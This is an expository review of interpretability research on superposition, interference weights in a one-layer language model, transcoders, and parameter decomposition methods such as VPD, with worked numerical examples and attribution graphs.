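Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. Five features fit into two dimensions if their vectors have length 1 and point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, the readings are:

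| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings for the four inactive features are interference, and here a simple nonlinear function removes them. The function fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their vectors add up to a vector of length 0.62 at 72 degrees, which is the same vector the network would store if only feature 2 were active, with a value of 0.62. Superposition therefore helps only if such overlaps are rare. When the features were active all the time, the trained network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three.

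According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), typical overlaps shrink in proportion to √(1/m), where m is the number of dimensions. For random directions in 256 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/16. But among 4,096 such directions, each overlaps its nearest neighbour by a little over 0.2.

Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 words occur in passages from Wikipedia. The vectors for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other. It is therefore impossible to tell from the angles alone whether an overlap is harmful.

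### Connections overlap as features do

A virtual weight is the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. If the features at both ends are in superposition, the connections between them are too. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Chris Olah shows that the interference between two connections is the overlap of their sources times the overlap of their targets.

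Suppose that five inputs and five outputs each use the pentagon above, and that the network stores a single connection of strength 1, from input 1 to output 1. The virtual weights among the first three inputs and outputs are then:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Input 2 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Input 3 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.65 |

One stored connection produces 25 nonzero virtual weights. The weight from input 3 to output 3 is large because it is the product of two negative overlaps, and a reader of the table could easily mistake it for a second real connection. Olah points out that connections can also reinforce each other. If the network also connects input 2 to output 2, input 3 to output 3 and so on, all with strength 1, each of those five virtual weights rises to 2.5.

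An interference weight is a virtual weight between interpretable units that arises from superposition and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. The method for finding such weights comes from *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025). They trained small networks to imitate a known set of connections among 128 features while passing the features through only 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues instead removed one virtual weight at a time and measured the change in the loss.

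In a simpler version, the researchers trained the same network from two random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. They call all these results very preliminary.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. It has 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and no normalisation or biases. They trained it on 98 million tokens of English text and program code. Its loss on held-out text was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for giving every token the same probability.

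Attention can stay as it is, because its query-key and output tables already connect tokens with tokens. The MLP is harder to include because its neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a connection to a neuron has no clear meaning.

Turner and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP but has only a few units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as follows, where x is the vector that the MLP receives:

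```
activations   z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
output        TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec
loss          |MLP(x) − TC(x)|²  +  λ × (sum of the activations z)
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss rewards accurate imitation, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Each unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector that determines when it activates and a decoder vector that it then adds to the output. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the token embeddings by the encoder vector. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, most of them Polish.

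The direct effect of one feature on another in a later layer is the first feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the second feature's encoder vector. This dot product is called a virtual weight. Only the activation changes with the text.

The transcoder in the tiny model has 4,096 features. It doesn't imitate the MLP perfectly, so Turner and colleagues add its error back to the logits at every token. The rewritten model then makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Its inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and its weights fall into six families:

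| From | To | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| current token or position | next-token logit | 21.0 million |
| current token or position | feature | 21.0 million |
| feature | next-token logit | 16.8 million |
| attended token or position | next-token logit | 83.9 million (4 heads) |
| attended token or position | feature | 83.9 million (4 heads) |
| current token or position | attended token or position (attention score) | 104.9 million (4 heads) |

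The rows for tokens in the first family are the product W_E W_U, the transition table of the model with no layers. The model has 331,350,016 virtual weights in total, more than 100 times its number of parameters. These weights cannot take arbitrary values, because they are all computed from the same 2.9 million parameters.

### "IN" and "utions"

The training text includes academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After "IN", it correctly predicts "E", although none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first, and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

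On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. A transition graph that keeps only the largest value in each row of W_E W_U would therefore include a transition that never occurred.

Training left this weight large because other paths in the tiny model already make "utions" very unlikely after "IN", so lowering the weight would barely improve the model's predictions. Without those other paths, as in the model with no layers, training would keep lowering the logit of a pair that never occurs. Lowering this one virtual weight would also change others, because the 4,096 cells in the row for "IN" all depend on the same 256 numbers. Turner and colleagues argue that there would be no reason for the weight to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately.

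### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

```
effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var_p(a)
```

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts when tokens are weighted by the model's probabilities p. If the weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, so the measure is unaffected by the arbitrary constant that makes raw logits hard to compare.

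For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes:

```
effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [ s² × p_j × (1 − p_j) ]
```

The number s is the activity of the source. For a current token, it is 1 where that token occurs and 0 elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that one token in 1,000 is "IN":

| Next token | Weight from "IN" | Probability after "IN" | Effectiveness (nats) |
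|---|---|---|---|
| utions | 3 | 0.00002 | 0.00000009 |
| E | 1 | 0.2 | 0.00008 |

The weight to "E" is a third as large but almost 900 times as effective. In the real model, the weight to "utions" was roughly a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

The second score, helpfulness, is the average change in the loss when the weight is set to zero. A positive value means that the weight was improving the predictions. For a weight to a single logit, the change at one position is:

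```
change in loss = ln( 1 − p_j × (1 − e^(−s × w)) )
                 + s × w    if token j really comes next
```

The logarithm appears because removing the weight changes the denominator of the softmax. With the invented figures, removing the weight to "E" raises the loss by 0.865 nats when "E" comes next and lowers it by 0.135 nats otherwise. If "E" follows "IN" 20% of the time, the weight reduces the loss by an average of 0.065 nats per occurrence of "IN". Since "utions" never follows "IN", only the logarithm remains for its weight. The logarithm is negative for any positive weight, so the weight to "utions" slightly raises the loss every time "IN" occurs.

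The two scores are related. If the model's probabilities were exactly right in every context, the average change in loss would equal the KL divergence that effectiveness estimates, which is never negative. So a weight can be harmful only where the model's predictions are wrong, which helps explain why the most effective weights are usually helpful.

Effectiveness takes much less computation than helpfulness. Turner and colleagues calculated it for all 331 million weights in one pass over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness needs far more data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. It also takes a lot of computation for weights that don't lead directly to a logit, so they measured it only for samples of weights, over a billion tokens.

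### Other weights re-ranked

Large virtual weights are sometimes the right ones to read. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are also helpful, and sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes their order.

For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, but some of the most harmful weights stay near the top, mixed with helpful ones. Effectiveness can't exclude the harmful weights because it measures only the size of a weight's effect.

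A feature's input weights can also be misleading. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of program code. Position in the text has little net effect on it, even though its largest positive input weights come from positions. Positions also reach the feature through attention, and whenever the input through these weights is higher, the input through attention is lower by almost the same amount.

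Sorting by effectiveness instead puts the line break near the top, along with several other whitespace tokens with strongly negative weights. All of these tokens receive similar input from attention when the context contains code such as "public" or ");". The negative weights keep the feature off at the other whitespace tokens, so it becomes strongly active only at line breaks. A list of the largest positive weights would miss this mechanism because it would leave out the negative weights.

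Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, taking extra samples from the most and least effective ones. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

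### How many weights can go

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Weights kept | Number of weights | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

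Removing 70% of the weights worsens the predictions by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% worsens them by less than 0.1. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, makes the predictions much worse. The pruned models also still include the transcoder's error correction, which comes from the original MLP and isn't part of any virtual weight.

Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse, except for negative weights from features to logits. The exception probably arises because effectiveness uses the token's current probability, which a negative weight has already lowered. If a weight of −5 keeps a token's probability at 0.0001, removing it would raise the probability to about 0.015, a KL divergence of 0.014 nats, but the effectiveness formula gives only 0.001.

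To estimate how many weights any filter would have to keep, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. Of these, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% figure is hard to interpret by itself because many of the averages are so close to zero that their signs are uncertain, and the weights with some effect split not far from evenly between positive and negative. But even the share of weights that are helpful with statistical confidence is in the tens of percent, which would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

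The helpful effect is far more concentrated. An estimated 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. In the whole model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Turner and colleagues suggest that this might be worthwhile if those weights were easy to interpret. But the estimate is based on fewer than 200 weights in the sample, and finding the right 8 million would require measuring helpfulness for all 331 million.

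In the sample, the total harm was about one thirteenth of the total help. If the sample is representative and the effects add up, harmful weights raise the model's loss by roughly 0.5 nats per token. The true increase could be quite different, because removing many weights together has effects that don't appear when each is removed alone.

### Better filter or better basis?

Turner and colleagues doubt that another way of ranking the weights would do much better. Helpfulness directly measures each weight's effect on the loss, and tens of percent of the weights are useful by that measure. Pruning by effectiveness can already cut the weights to a similar share before the loss gets worse. They conclude that the main obstacle is now the basis, the set of units they write the weights between.

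The same computation can require many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose a model has learned that tokens ending a word tend to precede tokens beginning one. With 1,000 tokens of the first kind and 2,000 of the second, this rule takes 2 million weights between individual tokens, all of them helpful. If the basis also had a unit for "ends a word" and a unit for "begins a word", 3,001 weights would be enough, one for each token and one between the two units. Filtering weights out of the longer description can't produce this shorter one.

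The argument is persuasive, but the count of helpful weights isn't a strict lower limit. Suppose one weight always adds 3 to a logit and another always subtracts 3. Removing either alone would make the prediction worse, so both would count as helpful, yet removing both would change nothing. The position inputs to the line-break feature cancel in a similar way. A filter that tests weights jointly might keep fewer.

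The 2025 toy model provides some evidence for this. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked that model's virtual weights with a learned filter, then set all but the highest-ranked to zero. The best pruned network had a lower loss than the complete one. But that network imitated connections that were already sparse, and nobody knows whether the tiny language model has a sparse description between tokens and features.

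The transcoder is the most obvious part of the basis to improve, since several of its features still respond to unrelated things. In larger models, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features nearly copy a single MLP neuron, and that most of the others change from one training run to the next. In one comparison of transcoders with about 32,000 features, only 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. A virtual weight that leads to a feature that changes between runs may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model.

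Transcoders, however, have a clear advantage over neurons at detecting bigrams. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in its strongest example. For neurons, the share was close to zero.

Parameter components, which researchers learn by splitting up the weights themselves, would give another basis. They too have virtual weights between them, and Turner and colleagues expect these to show similar interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one such method has yet to be tested on a model whose interference is known in advance.

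### One layer and no normalisation

The "utions" weight shows that a trained language model can have a large direct connection that only does harm. This conclusion doesn't depend on the transcoder, because tokens and logits need no learned features. We can't infer from this weight how common such weights are in larger models, where the balance between features and dimensions may differ.

Some of the harmful weights may also result from short training. The model saw each text only once, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Training the same model with more dimensions would help separate the two causes, since interference from superposition should weaken as the overlaps shrink.

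Most language models also use normalisation, which would make the effect of "IN" on "utions" vary from text to text, even along the direct path, so no single virtual weight would describe it exactly. Models with more layers also have paths that pass through several heads and features in succession.

The number of weights grows quickly too. Olah and colleagues mention transcoders with tens of millions of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs, far too many to remove one at a time and test each removal on a billion tokens. Researchers can still measure helpfulness for a small sample and use the results to check scores that take less compute, such as how often two features are active together.

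Anthropic's researchers had earlier used that kind of evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. One would expect this from interference, but it doesn't show that the weights do any harm. Two features may never be active together because a negative weight between them makes one suppress the other.

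## A small language model split into parameter components

Turner and colleagues found tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model and suspected that they had drawn those connections between the wrong units. Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights themselves. It searches for a set of simple pieces that add up to the weights, only a few of which the model needs at any one token.

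There are endlessly many ways to split a matrix into a sum. Take the small network that stores five features at the corners of a pentagon. Its first matrix has a column for each feature:

```
1.00    0.31   −0.81   −0.81    0.31
0.00    0.95    0.59   −0.59   −0.95
```

The matrix can be split into its two rows or its five columns. Splitting it into rows gives fewer pieces, but four of the five features depend on both. With columns, each feature depends on exactly one piece, so if only feature 1 is active, removing the other four pieces changes nothing. Parameter decomposition favors the column split, and an early version of the method recovered it from a network of this kind.

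The matrix that reads the features back out is more complicated, because the pieces for inactive features cause interference. The nonlinear function removes this interference, so those pieces can also be removed. Whether the model needs a piece depends on later computation in the network, which standard ways of factorising a matrix ignore.

### Three versions of the method

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. An APD component has a value for every parameter in the network, so one component can hold a fact such as "the sky is blue" even if it is spread over neurons in several layers. For each input, APD estimated how much each component influenced the output. It then ran the network with only the k most influential components and trained them to reproduce the original output.

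This took a lot of memory, because each component was as large as the network itself. Ten thousand components for the model described below would have contained about 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to choose k, and gradient-based estimates of influence can be wrong. For example, they tend to be too low when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, replaced the full-size components with much smaller pieces that each belong to one matrix. It trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs, instead of estimating influence from gradients, and tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. Later that year, other researchers used SPD to find the induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task and to decompose one layer of GPT-2 small.

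According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire, no application of SPD had checked whether the results hold under the worst choice of removals. When they tried SPD on language models, they found that random removals missed serious flaws. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for harmful removals during training. It also discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs, and fixes a smaller fault in SPD that let masks fall slightly below zero and sometimes split pieces unnecessarily. Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to decompose all the layers of a language model in this way.

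### Pieces, importances and masks

Each piece in VPD is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector u and a row vector v. (The paper calls it a subcomponent and reserves "component" for groups of pieces that work together.) The vector v determines what the piece reads from its input x, and u determines what it writes:

```
W  ≈  u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + ...

output of piece c  =  (v_c · x) × u_c
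```

A piece of a 768 × 768 matrix contains 1,536 numbers, while the whole matrix contains about 590,000. There may be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, as with the pentagon. A remainder holds whatever the pieces don't cover, so the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrix.

A second network, the causal importance function, assigns each piece a number g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. During training, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask m:

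```
m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) × r_c       with r_c anywhere from 0 to 1
```

A piece with g = 1 stays fully on. One with g = 0.3 can get any mask from 0.3 to 1, and one with g = 0 can get any mask from 0 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0. Whatever values r takes, the masked model should make nearly the same predictions as the original.

VPD cannot try every combination of r values, so it uses two kinds of mask. For random masks, it draws each r uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts r step by step to move the predictions as far from the original ones as it can.

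### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

Suppose two pieces, A and B, each add 3 to the logit of the right token, but a later layer caps the total at 3. Either piece is a backup for the other. In a second network, A adds 3 and B subtracts 3. Their combined effects are:

| Pieces kept | Backups | Opposites |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 3 |
| B only | 3 | −3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

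Removing one piece at a time would suggest that neither backup is needed. Removing both at once would suggest the same of the opposites.

VPD has to handle every row. If A and B are backups, only A needs an importance of 1, and B can then take any value. If they are opposites, both need an importance of 1, which incurs a larger penalty. But VPD also learns the pieces themselves, so if the opposites read the same direction, it can merge them into a single piece that does nothing.

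The rule also excludes lookup tables. A lookup table would have one piece for each training example, which produces the right output for that example and is marked as needed only there. With all the other pieces removed, it would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, but it would contain no information about how the model works. It fails when pieces made for other examples are partly switched on.

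For the same reason, explanations of separate inputs can be combined. If one set of pieces explains the model's behaviour on one sentence and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still explain both.

### The five terms of the loss

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original predictions under random masks | 0.5 |
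| Adversarial reconstruction | the same divergence under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | the sum of g^p over all pieces and positions | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | pieces that are needed often | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | the squared difference between each matrix and the sum of its pieces | 10,000,000 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. With p = 2, two pieces of importance 0.5 add a penalty of 0.25 each, which together is half the penalty for one piece of importance 1. This makes the early stages easier to optimise, but it favours many half-needed pieces. With p = 0.4, the two pieces add 0.76 each, so a single fully needed piece has a lower penalty.

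The frequency term favors splitting pieces that do several jobs. Suppose one piece serves two circuits that never operate at the same time, and each circuit needs it 50 times in a batch. Splitting the piece in two leaves the importance term unchanged, since 50 + 50 = 100. The frequency term multiplies each count s by log₂(1 + s), which gives 666 for one piece needed 100 times and 567 in total for two pieces needed 50 times each, so the split lowers this term. Bushnaq and colleagues added the term after noticing pieces that did one thing when their reading was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. They don't claim it is the best measure of simplicity.

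### What came out of 28 million weights

The decomposed model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and program code. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. Of these, 9,972 ended up in use, meaning each had an average importance above one in a million. The model needs an average of 205 pieces at each position in the text.

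For comparison, the 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, could produce that many pieces, and most tokens would use nearly all of them. VPD doesn't shorten the description of the whole model much, because the pieces in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. But for a single token, one has to look at only 1% to 3% as many numbers as the original matrices contain.

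How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them one removes:

| Pieces kept | Loss on new text (nats) | Share of training after which the original model reached this loss |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| every piece with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| every piece, multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
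| every piece with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the model keeps only the pieces that the decomposition marks as needed, its loss rises by 0.23 nats, and it predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training (last column). Much of what it learned later must therefore lie in the pieces marked as unneeded.

Adversarial masks do more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, the average KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so by step 160 the masked model was giving very low probability to tokens that the original model considered likely. The search weakened only pieces that the causal importance function had rated as at least partly removable.

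The number of components in use is more reassuring. VPD used about the same number when Bushnaq and colleagues made half, twice or four times as many available, and its accuracy hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones when more features are available.

They also compared the output vectors of smaller and larger decompositions. Of the smaller transcoder's features, 57% had more than one close match in the larger one, a sign of splitting, compared with 2.7% for VPD. That comparison is weaker than it looks because a piece with no match also counts as unsplit, and VPD pieces often have none. Between two runs that differed only in their random start, the best match for an output vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, just under the 0.5 that counted as close. For whole pieces the average was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained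 pieces but far too low for the two runs to have found the same pieces. Transcoders with the usual training were more consistent between runs, at 0.81 for the kind that imitates each layer separately. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. This is possible, but it means that a label on one piece describes only one run of the method.

### Against transcoders

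Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with the needed VPD components, and measured how much the loss rose. With the usual training for each method, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same number of active units, under all three ways of counting them.

The usual training favours VPD, however, because VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions while transcoders learn to imitate each layer. So they also trained transcoders on the final predictions. These come in two sorts, since the input to each transcoder can either be the original activations or include the errors of the transcoders before it. The increases in loss, in nats, were roughly:

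| | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer has the best result in every column. On original activations, the best transcoders do about half as much damage as VPD. But the transcoders fail badly under conditions that differ from their training, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors, since an accurate copy of each MLP would work in both columns. VPD is stable partly because its random masks expose it to many kinds of partial removal during training, and partly because its pieces are parts of the original matrices and pass through the original nonlinear functions.

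### Attention spread over several heads

VPD treats attention matrices like any others, and a single piece can extend over all the heads in a layer. This makes it possible to break an attention score into parts. If x_i is the normalised residual stream at the current position and x_j the one at the attended position, then apart from scaling:

```
score_h(i, j) = sum over query pieces q and key pieces k of
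                (v_q · x_i) × S_h(q, k, i − j) × (v_k · x_j)
```

S_h measures how well the outputs of the two pieces match in head h. It depends on the distance i − j because the model rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In the second layer, VPD uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which form 720 pairs. These pairs account for nearly everything that Elhage and colleagues would have put in query-key tables with 2.5 billion cells for each head. The pairs also apply beyond the first layer, where the residual stream no longer consists of token embeddings.

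One pair of query and key pieces is responsible for attention to the previous token. The model needs the query piece at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%. The two match best at short distances, in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query pieces one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

The same query piece also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and is needed at 16% of positions. One head attends to these boundaries a few tokens back, and another attends to them from much further away. In a third, more specific combination, the query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and the key piece responds to the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", mostly in one head and less in another, but a verb late in a passage may also attend to an unrelated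 "it" in an earlier sentence.

These pairs resemble the first two tokens of a skip-trigram, but a piece can stand for a whole class of tokens, such as linking verbs. Turner and colleagues had this kind of unit in mind.

### How the model gets from "princess" to "her"

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the pieces responsible for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and trained new importances for it alone. The aim was to use as few pieces as possible while keeping "her" likely under both random and adversarial masks. This left 150 pieces.

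They then drew arrows between the pieces to make an attribution graph. The strength of an arrow from piece a to piece b is:

```
(change in b's reading per unit change in a's reading)
      × a's reading × a's importance
```

The first factor counts only direct effects. To calculate it, they block the gradient at every other piece, so an influence that passes from a through c to b appears as two arrows. Working backwards from "her", the two strongest routes are:

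```
princess → MLP 1 → attention 4, value → attention 4, output → her
lost     → MLP 1 → MLP 3 → her
```

On the first route, two pieces in the first MLP respond to "princess". One of them also responds to female names, text about women, and some unrelated scientific text. A value piece in the last attention layer reads their output, and attention carries it one position forward to "lost", where an output piece raises the logit of "her". The query and key pieces are active almost everywhere, so this information moves through the model's general previous-token attention. Removing the output piece from the original model changed its top prediction to "his".

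The second route starts from the verb "lost". Pieces in the first MLP respond to it, and pieces in the third MLP then make pronouns more likely.

The second route depends on the current token and would appear in a bigram table, although not in those of Chen and colleagues, which leave out paths through two MLPs. The first route adds a contribution that depends on the previous token. The two routes together produce the probability of "her" after "lost", so no single piece contains it.

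The full graph is too large to read, so the temptation is to prune harder. Without the random and adversarial masks, only six pieces remain, and they closely match the strongest pieces on the two routes. The table shows the probability of "her" for both graphs:

| Pieces marked as needed | All others removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

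The six pieces can produce "her" on their own, and they also do this for "The lady lost". But the model contains other pieces that favour other words, and some combinations of those outweigh the six. Many of the remaining 144 pieces presumably counteract these combinations, so a graph of only six pieces makes the computation look much simpler than it is.

The larger graph is also flawed, because it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the original model's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues treat excessive accuracy as a sign that the smaller graphs are unfaithful, and the same reasoning ought to apply to the larger one. The cause is probably the training target, which rewards a high probability for "her" without penalising one that exceeds the model's own. Requiring the graph to match the model's full next-token distribution would be a better test.

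With "prince" in place of "princess", the model predicts "his" with probability 0.512. The graph has 160 pieces and shares 95 with the first, including those that detect the verb, but lacks the route that carries femaleness. The six-piece version for "his" contains pieces that respond to both sexes, though more often to men. With only those six pieces, the model predicts "his" even for the "princess" sentence, so "his" seems to be the default unless something female in the context overrides it.

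In a second example, which involves brackets, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". The graph has 158 pieces, and two of them, in the third and fourth MLPs, have the strongest arrows to ">". Removing both from the original model reduced the probability to 0.046 and made other closing symbols, such as ")", more likely. The model still predicted a closing symbol, but no longer the correct one. This test is better evidence than the arrows alone because it changes the original model.

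An attribution graph only records influences within one sentence. It can't be run to produce a prediction, and it doesn't show how two pieces combine when they feed the same neuron.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

If a component has only one function, changing what it writes should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They wanted the model to predict "o" after an emoticon's eyes, as in ":o", without changing its predictions after colons and semicolons in ordinary text. A token-to-token table has the same row for every colon, so editing that row would change the predictions after all of them.

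They found six pieces in the third MLP that respond almost exclusively to the start of an emoticon, and picked one. Its read vector v stayed the same. They replaced its write vector u with the output vector of "o", scaled to a chosen strength:

```
new u = −α × (output vector of "o") / (its length)
```

The minus sign is there because this piece has negative readings on emoticons. The edit needs no training, and it makes the piece add a positive multiple of the output vector of "o" to the residual stream wherever it detects an emoticon, which raises the logit of "o".

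To judge the manual edit's side effects, they compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. They trained LoRA changes to the same matrix to produce "o" after the eyes of an emoticon and to leave the surrounding text alone. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

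Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as evidence that VPD finds real mechanisms inside the model. The edit does show that this component can distinguish an emoticon's colon from an ordinary one. But the researchers chose the task because its components looked unusually clean, and they call the example cherry-picked. Some of the side effects may also come from the layer between the edited matrix and the output.

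A hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used a similar approach, training selected pieces of the same model. The results improved when the author switched to a single piece whose label mentioned only German. This also suggests that labels can guide an edit, though again the evidence is one example.

### How much robustness is enough?

It is too strict to require that every possible combination of removals be harmless. Suppose that 10,000 unneeded pieces each shift some logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With all of them on, the shifts cancel, and random removals change the logit by less than 1. An adversary that keeps only the upward half shifts it by 50. The pieces are still irrelevant in any normal sense, because this shift is only the sum of many small interference effects.

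Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary when they evaluate a decomposition. It has to use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, which makes it hard to exploit coincidences in any one of them. They also suggest choosing which removals to test based on what the decomposition will be used for. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove the pieces that matter in texts about biology, and needs to know that this won't hurt the model's performance on other texts. It hardly matters if removing a combination of pieces that nobody would choose breaks the model.

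This is sensible, but it leaves no fixed standard. Robustness is demanded mainly so that explanations of separate sentences can be combined into an explanation of the model, and they admit that they don't know whether 20 steps' worth is enough for that.

They suspect that many published subnetworks are as incomplete as the six-piece graph. Much research on subnetworks trains masks as Chang and Bergen did for bigrams, then checks whether the behaviour survives with everything else turned off, and the six-piece graph passes that test. Testing with random masks doesn't solve the problem, since a 14-piece graph for "her" survived them but also collapsed under adversarial masks.

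How serious this is depends on what a study claims. A subnetwork that predicts bigrams when everything else is off is sufficient for predicting them, and the adversarial result doesn't change that. But its sufficiency doesn't imply that the rest of the model plays no part. The collapse to below 0.0005 may also overstate the problem somewhat, because a graph for one sentence has no batch to share masks across, so the adversary may have had more freedom to exploit interference than in the main evaluation.

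### What the decomposition leaves out

VPD did not decompose the embedding and unembedding, which hold 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. This model uses the same matrix for both, so its direct path is symmetric apart from a scaling factor for each row. Any preference for one order of two words must therefore come mainly from the layers, which VPD does cover. But the published graphs explain predictions for three short prompts, and building a transition table would still require tracing the components for every current token.

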